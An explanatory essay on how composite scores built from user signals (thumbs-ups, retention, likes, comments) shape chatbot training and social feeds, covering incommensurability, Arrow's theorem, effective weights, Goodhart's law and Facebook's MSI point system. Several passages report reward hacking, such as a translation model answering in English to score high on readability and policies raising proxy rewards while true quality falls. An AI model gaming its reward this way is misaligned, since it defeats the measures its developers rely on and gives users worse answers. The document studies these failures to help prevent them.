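Looking for the right exchange rate between signals assumes that there is one. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known reason for doubt. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a small pay rise for the lawyer would make the legal career better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to, so the careers can't have been equally good.

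Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument and gives its general form. If A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is better than A but not better than B, then A and B are not equally good. So none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between A and B.

If the argument is right, it is a problem for any composite score, because one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. Suppose one chatbot saves pupils time, another teaches them more, and neither is better overall, so both score 70. An update to the first saves pupils another ten seconds a day, so its score must rise above 70. If the updated chatbot still isn't better than the one that teaches more, its higher score is wrong, and no other three numbers would get all the comparisons right.

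Perhaps one of Raz's careers is better and people just can't tell which. Chang replies with an easier case. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds neither better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. It's hard to see what the drinker could be ignorant of, since nobody is better placed to know what tastes good to them. This is persuasive about drinks, but Chang recognises that a sceptic could accept it and still say that people don't know which career is better, because they have no such authority about careers. Comparing the value of learning with that of free time looks more like comparing careers.

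Other philosophers, including John Broome, attribute the hard cases to vagueness. Some people are clearly bald and some clearly aren't, but for others there is no fact of the matter, and counting their hairs wouldn't help. "Better than" may have borderline cases too. Broome has a technical argument that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle behind his argument. A simpler reason to favour the vagueness view is that it explains the hard cases using only something everyone already accepts, that words are vague.

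Chang adds a fourth relation to better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She imagines a long line of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect and ending with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang thinks that one small step along the line can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Michelangelo must also be comparable with Mozart. If neither is better and they aren't equal, they must be related in some other way. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument relies on vagueness in the phrase "comparable with". It would then resemble the old puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, although removing enough grains does.

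A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because they have to work with a range of exchange rates either way. If the hard cases are vague or on a par, a range of rates is acceptable, and more data about users won't narrow it to one. If ignorance explains the hard cases, one rate is correct, but the developer doesn't know which.

Even when no rate is uniquely right, there is an argument for using a composite. Suppose Raz's chooser takes the musical career, later swaps it for a slightly worse legal career than the one originally on offer, and then swaps that for a slightly worse musical career. Each swap looks permissible because neither option is better, but the chooser ends up with a worse version of the career they started with. A company could make its chatbot worse in the same way over three releases. A fixed composite prevents this because if no release lowers the score, the last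 can't score below the first. This works even if the company picks its rate arbitrarily from the acceptable range, as long as it keeps to that rate.

### Can a designer use rankings alone?

Someone who distrusts exchange rates might want a rule that looks only at how each signal orders the candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that such rules face a severe limit. His theorem was about combining voters' preferences, but Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied it to the criteria by which scientists choose theories, such as accuracy and simplicity, by treating each criterion as a voter. User signals can take the same role. With at least three candidates and a finite number of signals, no rule meets all of these conditions:

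- The rule produces a consistent overall ranking, whatever rankings the signals give it.
- A candidate that beats another on every signal also beats it overall.
- The overall order of two candidates depends only on how the signals rank those two.
- No signal is a dictator, meaning that whichever candidate is ahead on that signal always comes out ahead overall.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, which is why C could decide between A and B. Comparing each pair of models by a majority of signals breaks the first condition. Suppose three models rank X, Y, Z by thumbs-ups, Y, Z, X by retention, and Z, X, Y by the persistence of code edits. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each on two signals out of three.

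With just two signals, there is a short proof for rules that treat all pairs of models alike. Suppose X gets more thumbs-ups than Z, and Z has higher retention. If the rule ranks X higher, it must rank the model with more thumbs-ups higher in every such conflict, because it uses only rankings. Thumbs-ups then decide every conflict. If the rule ranks Z higher, retention decides them all. The only way to avoid both outcomes is a tie. Now take a model Y that is slightly worse than X on both signals, but still ahead of Z on thumbs-ups and behind it on retention. The rule must also tie Y and Z. X and Y are then both tied with Z, and so with each other, even though X is better on both signals. This is the small-improvement argument again, with X as the improved version of Y.

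One way out is to let one signal, the "dictator", decide the ranking and use the others only to break ties. Okasha considers this for scientists who put fit with the data first, and objects that real data contain noise, so the theory that fits best isn't always the one to prefer. A chatbot company that put thumbs-ups first would have the same problem, because a model with 1.001 thumbs-ups per hundred would beat one with 1.000, no matter how many more users came back to the second.

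Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argues that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to scientific theories, because some criteria can rank a given set of theories in only one way. New data can change which theory fits better, but not which is simpler. There are more than two billion possible pairs of rankings of seven theories, but at most 511 can arise in Morreau's simple model of science. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts the point about simplicity but replies that an impossibility result may still hold with far fewer cases.

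Morreau's objection has less force for user signals. People could have reacted differently to the same chatbot, so thumbs-ups and retention resemble fit with the data more than simplicity. Morreau also proves a version of the theorem that applies when the rule treats all pairs alike and the candidates are so varied that every pattern of rankings occurs among some three of them. A training reward that applies one formula to millions of responses treats all pairs alike, and the responses are probably varied enough.

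### What richer information adds

The economist Amartya Sen found a better way around the theorem, which is to use amounts as well as rankings. This works only if amounts of one signal can be compared with amounts of another. Suppose X is ahead of Z on thumbs-ups and behind it on retention. If the developer can rescale either signal at will, it can make either gap look larger, so the sizes of the gaps can't settle which is better. An exchange rate prevents this by fixing how much of one signal counts for as much as a given amount of the other. A designer who refuses to set one gives up the information that would get around the theorem.

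Okasha notes an exception for ratio scales without negative values, where percentage changes are comparable even if the units are not. A developer could multiply minutes by thumbs-ups, which gives A 20 and B 18. If time is measured in seconds, the products are 1,200 and 1,080, so A stays ahead by the same proportion. But this formula assumes that doubling the thumbs-ups makes up for halving the time. The developer could change that trade-off by raising one signal to a different power, such as by taking the square root of a programme's appreciation score, but someone would still have to choose the power.

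Another option is to grade each signal with terms such as "excellent", "good" and "poor". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* shows that ranking candidates by their median grade can satisfy versions of all Arrow's conditions, and Gaertner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, propose shared grades for scientific theories. But the grades have to mean the same thing for every signal. If the threshold for "good" can vary freely between signals, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's result applies. A developer who uses grades therefore has to decide what retention rate is as good as a given rate of thumbs-ups.

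Once a designer allows comparisons between unlike signals, too many rules for combining them are acceptable. Okasha connects this with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that two scientists can weigh accuracy against simplicity differently without either being irrational. Two developers can likewise give a thumbs-up different weights, and both can still compute a combined score.

Usage data can inform the choice of weights but can't settle it. A developer could derive the exchange rates from the logs by fitting the weights so that the composite predicts retention as closely as possible. Those rates would be right only if retention is what the developer ought to want, which can't be established from data on how often people come back.

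## How does adding signals change what gets optimised?

Even after a developer has chosen a weight for each signal, the combined score may favour candidates nobody expected, because the ranking also depends on how much each signal varies and which signals rise and fall together. Facebook once counted an emoji reaction as five likes, but that ratio alone doesn't show whether reactions or likes had more effect on the order of posts in people's feeds.

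### Equal weights and unequal influence

A signal's effective weight is how much it moves the composite, given its spread and its correlation with the other signals. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, weighted equally. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 78 per cent of the variance in the scores. The paper gives 1.6 per cent for each of the other two, but the correct figure is 11, because the shares have to add up to 100.

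Standardising each signal (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) removes the effect of spread but not of correlation. Suppose a developer standardises thumbs-ups, hearts and next-day returns and gives each a weight of one third. Across the candidate models, thumbs-ups and hearts correlate at 0.8, and returns are independent of both. Each signal has the same correlation with this average as with the sum of the three. The variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6, so its standard deviation is 2.14. The covariance of thumbs-ups with the sum is 1 (from thumbs-ups themselves) plus 0.8 (from hearts), which gives a correlation of 1.8 ÷ 2.14 = 0.84. Hearts have the same correlation. Returns have a covariance of only 1, so their correlation is 0.47 despite their equal weight.

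A signal's effective weight can also be expressed as a share, which is the covariance of the weighted signal with the composite divided by the composite's variance. By this measure, thumbs-ups and hearts have 39 per cent each and returns have 22 per cent. The developer gave two thirds of the weight to users' immediate reactions, the thumbs-ups and hearts, but these have 78 per cent of the influence. Returns would need 1.8 times their current weight to correlate with the composite as strongly as the other two signals do.

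International bodies and newspapers have long used composite indicators to rank countries and universities, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) gives technical guidelines for building them. Paruolo and colleagues compared the weights in six composites with each component's actual influence. In the 2008 Times Higher Education university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20 per cent but only about 9 per cent of the influence. The weights in the 2009 Human Development Index ranged from 11 to 33 per cent, but its four indicators correlated so strongly that all had about the same influence, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". Negative correlations can also make a component's influence differ from its weight. In an index of sustainability, two components had equal weights, but holding one constant would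 have cut the index's variance by 67 per cent and holding the other constant by only 9 per cent. A chatbot composite that combined conversation length with user satisfaction could have the same problem, since Google's developers had longer conversations when they were unhappy.

Changing the weights often can't fix the mismatch. Paruolo and colleagues tried to find weights that would produce the stated importance for five of the indices, and in four of them at least one weight would have had to be negative. Suppose two signals correlate at 0.8. If the developer drops one, the composite consists only of the other, so the dropped signal still correlates with the composite at 0.8, and reducing that correlation further would require a negative weight.

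This also shows a limit of using correlation to measure influence. A signal with zero weight can't influence training, however strongly it correlates with the composite. Effective weight is most useful when a developer is choosing among existing candidates, because training produces new responses on which hearts and thumbs-ups may not be correlated.

### Spread matters in training too

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, takes several responses to the same prompt, adds up each one's rewards and standardises the totals within the group. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that the rewards with the largest spread dominate these totals. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the standardised total are 0.20 and 0.98.

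Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, and scored 0.99 for readability. An AI judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36 per cent of the time. When the researchers standardised each reward before adding them, the judge preferred the trained model's translations 69 per cent of the time.

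Standardising the signals is still a choice of weights. If every response in a group is about equally readable, dividing the readability scores by their tiny standard deviation makes trivial differences in readability count as much as large differences in accuracy.

### How a new reward dilutes an old one

The drift penalty described earlier, β × log(new probability ÷ starting probability), makes it possible to calculate what a new reward does to an old one. At the optimum, reward minus penalty is the same for every response, because otherwise the algorithm could gain by moving probability to a response where it was higher. The trained policy therefore gives each response a probability proportional to:

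starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give answers A and B, and β is 0.1. Answer A scores 0.3 higher than B on a reward for accuracy. The developer then adds a reward for predicted thumbs-ups, on which B scores 0.2 higher than A.

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on thumbs-ups | A's lead in total reward | A's chance against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 95% |
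| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 73% |
| 1 | 2 | −0.10 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 62% |

The preference flips when B's weighted lead on the new signal exceeds A's weighted lead on the old one, but the new signal weakens the old one well before that point. In the last row, the developer has kept the weights adding up to 1, which halves the weight on accuracy. Even if users liked A and B equally, A's chance would therefore fall from 95 to 82 per cent. OpenAI believes that new reward signals weakened its primary one before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

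Adding a signal can reverse many comparisons. If the weighted gaps on the two signals are uncorrelated, normally distributed and equally spread out, the new signal reverses a quarter of all comparisons. If the new signal's gaps are half as spread out, it reverses about 15 per cent. Many of the reversed pairs were nearly tied on the old signal, so reversing them may do less harm. Reversing a comparison that the old signal got wrong is an improvement.

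An experiment at NVIDIA suggests that training can favour the easier reward almost regardless of its weight. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). A small model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness dipped. A larger model's score on AIME, a hard maths competition, fell from 55.4 to 50.2 per cent after training with GRPO, even though one of the two rewards was for correct answers. The larger model improved on the other four benchmarks, and shorter answers probably reduce accuracy more on hard problems.

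Halving the weight on the length reward changed the share of over-long AIME answers by less than half a percentage point with GRPO, and only cutting it to a quarter made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers raised the AIME score to 53.3 per cent, but it also raised the share of over-long answers from 2 to 29 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also found that GRPO loses information by adding rewards before standardising them. If the model writes two responses and one meets neither goal, the other gets the same standardised score whether it meets one goal or both.

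### Why stronger optimisation widens the gap

Lowering β, training for longer or generating more candidates optimises the composite more strongly, including its errors. Goodhart's law describes this problem and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant.

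Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect correlation between the signal and quality. Of fifty models, the one with the most thumbs-ups is probably good but probably also lucky, so its score overstates its quality. In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down outside it. Ten-minute conversations might be more useful than two-minute ones, but five-hour conversations might not be better still.

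Causal Goodhart occurs when a developer selects for something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training on it then produces longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure, as radio stations did when they ran competitions during a survey.

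Adding signals gives the policy more ways to raise the total score without raising quality, and it tends to improve whichever signal is easiest to improve.

How much damage this does depends largely on how common very large errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a proxy as the sum of the true goal and an error. If the two are independent and normally distributed, and the goal has twice the variance of the error, about two thirds of a very high score comes from the goal. They call this case benign because the goal keeps rising as the developer selects for higher scores, even though the proxy becomes almost useless for ranking the best candidates. If the error is heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than in a normal distribution, the highest scores can come mostly from error. In one of their examples, the largest errors tend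 to occur when the goal is low, and selecting for ever higher scores drives the goal to its minimum.

A composite is as heavy-tailed as its most heavy-tailed signal. Each reader can give an answer at most one thumbs-up, but a few sessions last for many hours. If a developer adds uncapped minutes to thumbs-ups, the very highest scores will go to very long sessions, even if time has only a small positive weight. Capping the minutes or taking their logarithm reduces this problem. The drift penalty may not be enough, since Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that, with heavy-tailed rewards, there is always a policy that gets an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a small penalty while its true reward is low.

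*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the proxy reward rose during training while the gap between it and true quality steadily widened. The gains in proxy reward were concentrated in responses that a more reliable check rejected.

### What the composite leaves out

Measuring the included signals better wouldn't solve the problem of missing ones. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of these four quantities. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of their squares can't exceed 100.

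Suppose that none of the four can fall below zero, and that the feed starts with revenue and quality at 2 each and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. The designer optimises only revenue and quality because they are easier to measure. At first the total rises, reaching 20 if all four pass through 5 together. But the optimiser continues until revenue and quality are both 7.1 and the other two are zero, which lowers the total to 14.1. Changing the weights on revenue and quality can't help, because the optimiser still gains by taking resources from the other two. Adding diversity to the objective raises the final total to 17.3, still slightly below the starting total.

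The outcome is worse in the general theorem, where optimising any fixed objective that omits some attribute eventually pushes overall value below any given level, if the omitted attribute can fall low enough. The proof assumes that people always want more of every attribute, that increasing one without limit requires giving up others, and that the optimiser never stops. It also assumes that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which typically holds when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the last.

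That last assumption is the least realistic for chatbots, because developers limit training and penalise drift. An omitted quality may also improve along with a measured one for a while. So the theorem doesn't predict that a particular training run will do harm, but it does show that an objective which has worked so far may not be safe to optimise harder. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that small steps improve overall value if the objective covers the attributes that currently matter most at the margin and the optimiser doesn't waste resources. The designer has to update the objective when different attributes come to matter most.

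In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a similar problem with pay, in which a worker divides effort between several tasks. When the tasks compete for the worker's time, higher pay for a measured task draws effort away from an unmeasured one. Teachers paid by test results, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. The employer may do better with weaker incentives on the measured task, or even a fixed salary. A language model's tasks can also compete, because answers have limited length and each change from the starting model adds to the drift penalty. By analogy, a developer who can't measure learning may want to put less weight on time saved, even with excellent data on it.

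Signals such as continued conversation carry a further risk, because they are often only a means to something valuable. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that earns a large reward for reaching a goal but must then wait a long time before trying again. If the designer gives the step before the goal even a twentieth of that reward, the agent earns the most by staying on that step forever. A tutoring bot might similarly earn 100 points for solving a pupil's problem and 5 for each turn of conversation. If solving a problem means waiting a hundred turns for the next one, prolonging the conversation without solving the problem earns about five times as much. The result depends on an agent that plans over many turns, so it applies less to training that scores one response at a time.

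### Pooling different users

A reward model trained on many people's choices combines their preferences as well as the signals. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model, most obviously who made the choice. They proved that standard preference learning with hidden context ranks responses by a Borda count, here the average probability that a response beats the others. This gives the same ranking as the points version in the previous section. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from a fixed set of responses, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

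The result matters because a Borda count does not measure how strongly people feel. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off pupils, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 per cent of pupils lose 1 unit of value from reading about it and the other 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning the grant then adds an average of 1.2 units per pupil. But it wins only 20 per cent of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 1.4 points below the alternative, and training makes the chatbot mention it less.

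Preference learning does rank responses by average value when the differences between people behave like random noise with the same distribution for every response, but in the grant example they don't. No method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, because a pupil who slightly prefers an answer and one who desperately needs it make the same choice. Ignoring intensity can be an advantage, since it limits the influence of a small group with extreme views. But people can still gain influence by misreporting their preferences, for instance by ranking a popular rival to their favourite answer below answers they like even less.

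The criterion behind a rating can also be hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher 52 per cent of the time. The figure was 4 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25 per cent for one trained on both. The mix of comparisons acted as an implicit weight on harmlessness, so a developer who collected more helpfulness data would change that weight.

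A reward model that predicts thumbs-ups on single responses learns the average thumbs-up rate among the people who rate, so frequent raters have the most influence.

### When more signals make a better measure

Adding signals can also reduce error. If several signals measure the same thing on the same scale, and each is wrong for its own reasons, their errors partly cancel when averaged. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for the effective number of independent judges in a group of J judges whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ:

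effective number = J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as only 1.8 judges with independent errors, and even a thousand would count as fewer than two.

Adding a noisy signal can also make an average less accurate. If the existing signal has an error variance of 1 and a new, independent one has an error variance of 4, their simple average has an error variance of 1.25. Giving the existing signal 80% of the weight and the new one 20% reduces the variance to 0.8, so the new signal helps if the developer knows roughly how noisy it is.

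Stronger optimisation requires more independent signals. Afrin and Shihab show that when a developer picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most about √(2v × ln K) on average, where v measures the spread of the averaged error. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies this limit by 1.7. Bringing it back down would take three times as many effective judges. A developer who starts with one judge can't achieve that by adding others whose errors correlate at 0.5, no matter how many they add.

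Tests of combined reward models fit this theory. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that averaging several reward models reduced reward hacking, where a policy exploits a reward's errors, and that it worked better when the models were pretrained separately. But some kinds of hacking survived because all the models made similar mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several AI evaluators made the reward smoother, but with extended training the reward still rose while accuracy on maths problems fell. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training against a set of plausible proxies instead of a single average. That avoids relying on one set of weights, but the developer still has to judge how closely a plausible proxy must track the true reward.

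Agreement between signals can't show that they are right. If every judge overrates confident answers by the same amount, their scores look exactly as they would if confident answers really were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence or further assumptions. They suggest checking against two sources whose errors have different causes, such as an exact test of correctness and a separate judge.

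Errors in different user signals are often correlated. Thumbs-ups, hearts and grateful replies mostly come from the same person soon after reading the same answer, so if that person misses a false claim, all three will be wrong. For a coding assistant, automated tests are a more useful addition, because they can fail on code that the programmer liked.

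## What happened when social platforms put weights on likes, comments and shares?

In late 2017 Facebook's staff had little more than a month to decide how much a comment should count relative to a like. Users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, and writing fewer posts of their own. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article that drew on internal documents, reports that the teams studying the decline never found its cause, but concluded that the amount of video and other professional content was probably part of the problem. Facebook decided to rank posts in the News Feed, its main page, by a new composite called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

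In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but cited research that passive viewing was worse for their well-being than contact with friends and family. The company said less about its worry that users might eventually leave. An employee connected the two motives in an internal training video, arguing that people will probably leave an app that is bad for them.

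### How Facebook chose the points

*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, by Metz for CNN, quotes a note of 21 December 2017 in which Facebook staff asked how they could use "rigorous research and science" to set the weights in the time they had. The staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback were meaningful to give and receive. The people surveyed cared more about who gave the feedback than about whether it was a comment or a share.

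The team also used experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. They predicted from the results how many new posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. The weights therefore depended partly on how meaningful people said a reaction was and partly on how well it kept people posting, which Facebook wanted to increase.

On Facebook's final scale for early 2018, a like earned 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5. A comment, message or reshare earned 30 if it was "significant", meaning that it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words) or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video. Metz gives 15 points for replying to an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz list 5 for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP. Facebook then adjusted the points for the relationship between the two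 people, multiplying them by 0.5 if the two only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

A five-word insult from a stranger therefore earned 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, objected that the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. In the survey, many users also put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as being between the sharer and the sharer's friends, yet a plain reshare earned as many points as an emoji reaction.

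Facebook's spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because likes, comments and shares already affected the ranking. She also said that a "significant amount" of internal and external research had led to MSI, and that the company had tried it at different strengths in three tests before the launch. Such tests can show how users respond to a new feed, but they are much worse at predicting how publishers will respond, because a publisher has little reason to change what it makes for a small group of test users.

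### What the points rewarded

MSI worked at first by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 that lists time in the News Feed among the things that rose. The two accounts may refer to different measures.

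The gains weren't uniform. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September they had identified 11 countries where Facebook combined MSI with more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

Users were less happy with the result than the usage figures suggest. In repeated surveys in summer 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had fallen. But one internal memo found that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and meaningful to users, so the multipliers for relationships may have helped. The problems came mainly from the points for comments and reshares.

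That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were doing best. One post, about things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all of those comments were significant and came from strangers, they earned 144,000 points, the same total that 16,000 compliments of that kind would have earned.

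Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, but Facebook's researchers found some support for his complaint. In November 2018 they reported that links to BuzzFeed with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the same was true of other popular publishers. A publisher could therefore profit from making people angry. The comments didn't necessarily cause the clicks, since a shocking headline could produce both.

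Political parties described the same incentive. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative, according to an internal report by Facebook researchers from April 2019. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that attacks its opponents has a reason to blame Facebook. Still, it is striking that parties in several countries complained to Facebook itself, which they relied on to reach voters.

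Facebook's staff proposed changes, including one to a component called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it. She reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

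This meant that fixes to the composite metric were judged by their effect on that same metric. If provocative posts attract many comments, showing fewer of them will usually lower MSI, even when users are better off. A team can defend almost any weight by that standard. In August 2021, after surveys in which users asked for less politics, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely users were to comment on or share political posts.

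The size of the scores caused another problem. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (The Washington Post) that an average post scored a few hundred, but a data scientist found in 2019 that scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion. Facebook demoted some suspect posts by halving their scores, but a post that scored a billion would still be at the top of a feed after its score was halved. The multiplier for live video could reach 600 until Facebook capped it at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

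### "Angry" goes from five points to none

Facebook introduced the reactions "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" in 2016, and from 2017 its ranking counted each as five likes. Staff reasoned that a reaction took an extra step and so showed a stronger response. One employee asked whether the weighting would fill the News Feed with controversial posts instead of agreeable ones, in a message reproduced by Nieman Lab (2021). Another warned that the weighting could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

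In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts containing misinformation, toxic political content and low-quality news. Some staff defended anger as a normal human emotion and pointed out that posts against a corrupt government might need anger to spread. Reactions also meant different things in different countries, and in Myanmar people took "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

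Facebook cut the weight in stages. The table applies each set of weights to two invented posts. Post A has 100 likes and 20 "love" reactions, and post B has 60 likes and 60 "angry" reactions.

| Period | Weight of "angry" | Weight of "love" | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 | 200 | 360 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 180 | 300 |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 | 1.5 | 130 | 150 |
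| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 140 | 60 |

Cutting the weight of all reactions together reduced B's lead but left it ahead. The order changed only when Facebook gave different reactions different weights. Staff had proposed this in 2019, but the company rejected it at the last minute because, as one of them later wrote, treating all emotions the same seemed more cautious. Research showing that people disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts helped change the decision. Public relations also played a part. In a July 2020 document, staff described asking the communications team whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders.

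After Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, and were no less active. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off. That is plausible, but they give no effect sizes. Facebook also raised the weight of "love" and "sad" that September and, in the same revision, stopped counting single-character comments, each of which had been worth 15 likes. These changes may also have contributed to the improvement.

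Critics thought the Post had exaggerated the importance of "angry". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that all five reactions started with the same weight, so Facebook hadn't singled out anger to promote. (Techdirt also says that only "angry" fell to 4 in 2018, but Merrill and Oremus report that the other reactions fell with it.) The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry" and that "love" therefore had far more influence.

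The Post's own figures support Cato's arithmetic. In a 2020 document, Facebook counted 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" reactions a week. At five points each, the "love" reactions would be worth 55 billion points and the "angry" reactions about 2 billion, which is less than 2 per cent of the points from all three.

But a signal that is rare on average can still determine the order of the posts where it is common. If "angry" is rare on holiday photos but common on political news, its weight matters a great deal for political news. The New Republic describes a Pew Research Center analysis in which "angry" overtook "love" on posts by members of Congress after the 2016 election. Cato is right about Facebook as a whole, but its totals can't show what happened to politics on Facebook.

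The documents behind this reporting came from Frances Haugen, a former employee, whose lawyers gave redacted copies to Congress. They are good evidence of the weights, of what staff believed and of what they told their managers, but weaker evidence of how much the weights changed public debate. Facebook told reporters that its software could take more than 10,000 signals into account, and outsiders can't test what would have happened in 2018 with different weights. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said a ranking change hadn't caused the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is surely true, but Facebook's researchers had made the narrower claim that the formula rewarded people for making those divisions worse.

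### What Twitter and X have disclosed

Outsiders learned Facebook's weights from a leak. Twitter published its own on GitHub, a code-sharing site, when it released its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that in the first version a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the tweet's author answered 75 times as much. Twitter soon revised the weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a reply at 13.5, half its former weight, with a like still at 0.5 and a retweet at 1. Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* lists the weight for reporting a tweet as about −369.

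These weights multiply predicted probabilities, as TikTok's do. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Predicted action | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Retweet | 1% | 1 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 1% | 13.5 | 0.135 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 0.2% | 75 | 0.150 |
| Report | 0.04% | −369 | −0.148 |
| Total | | | 0.172 |

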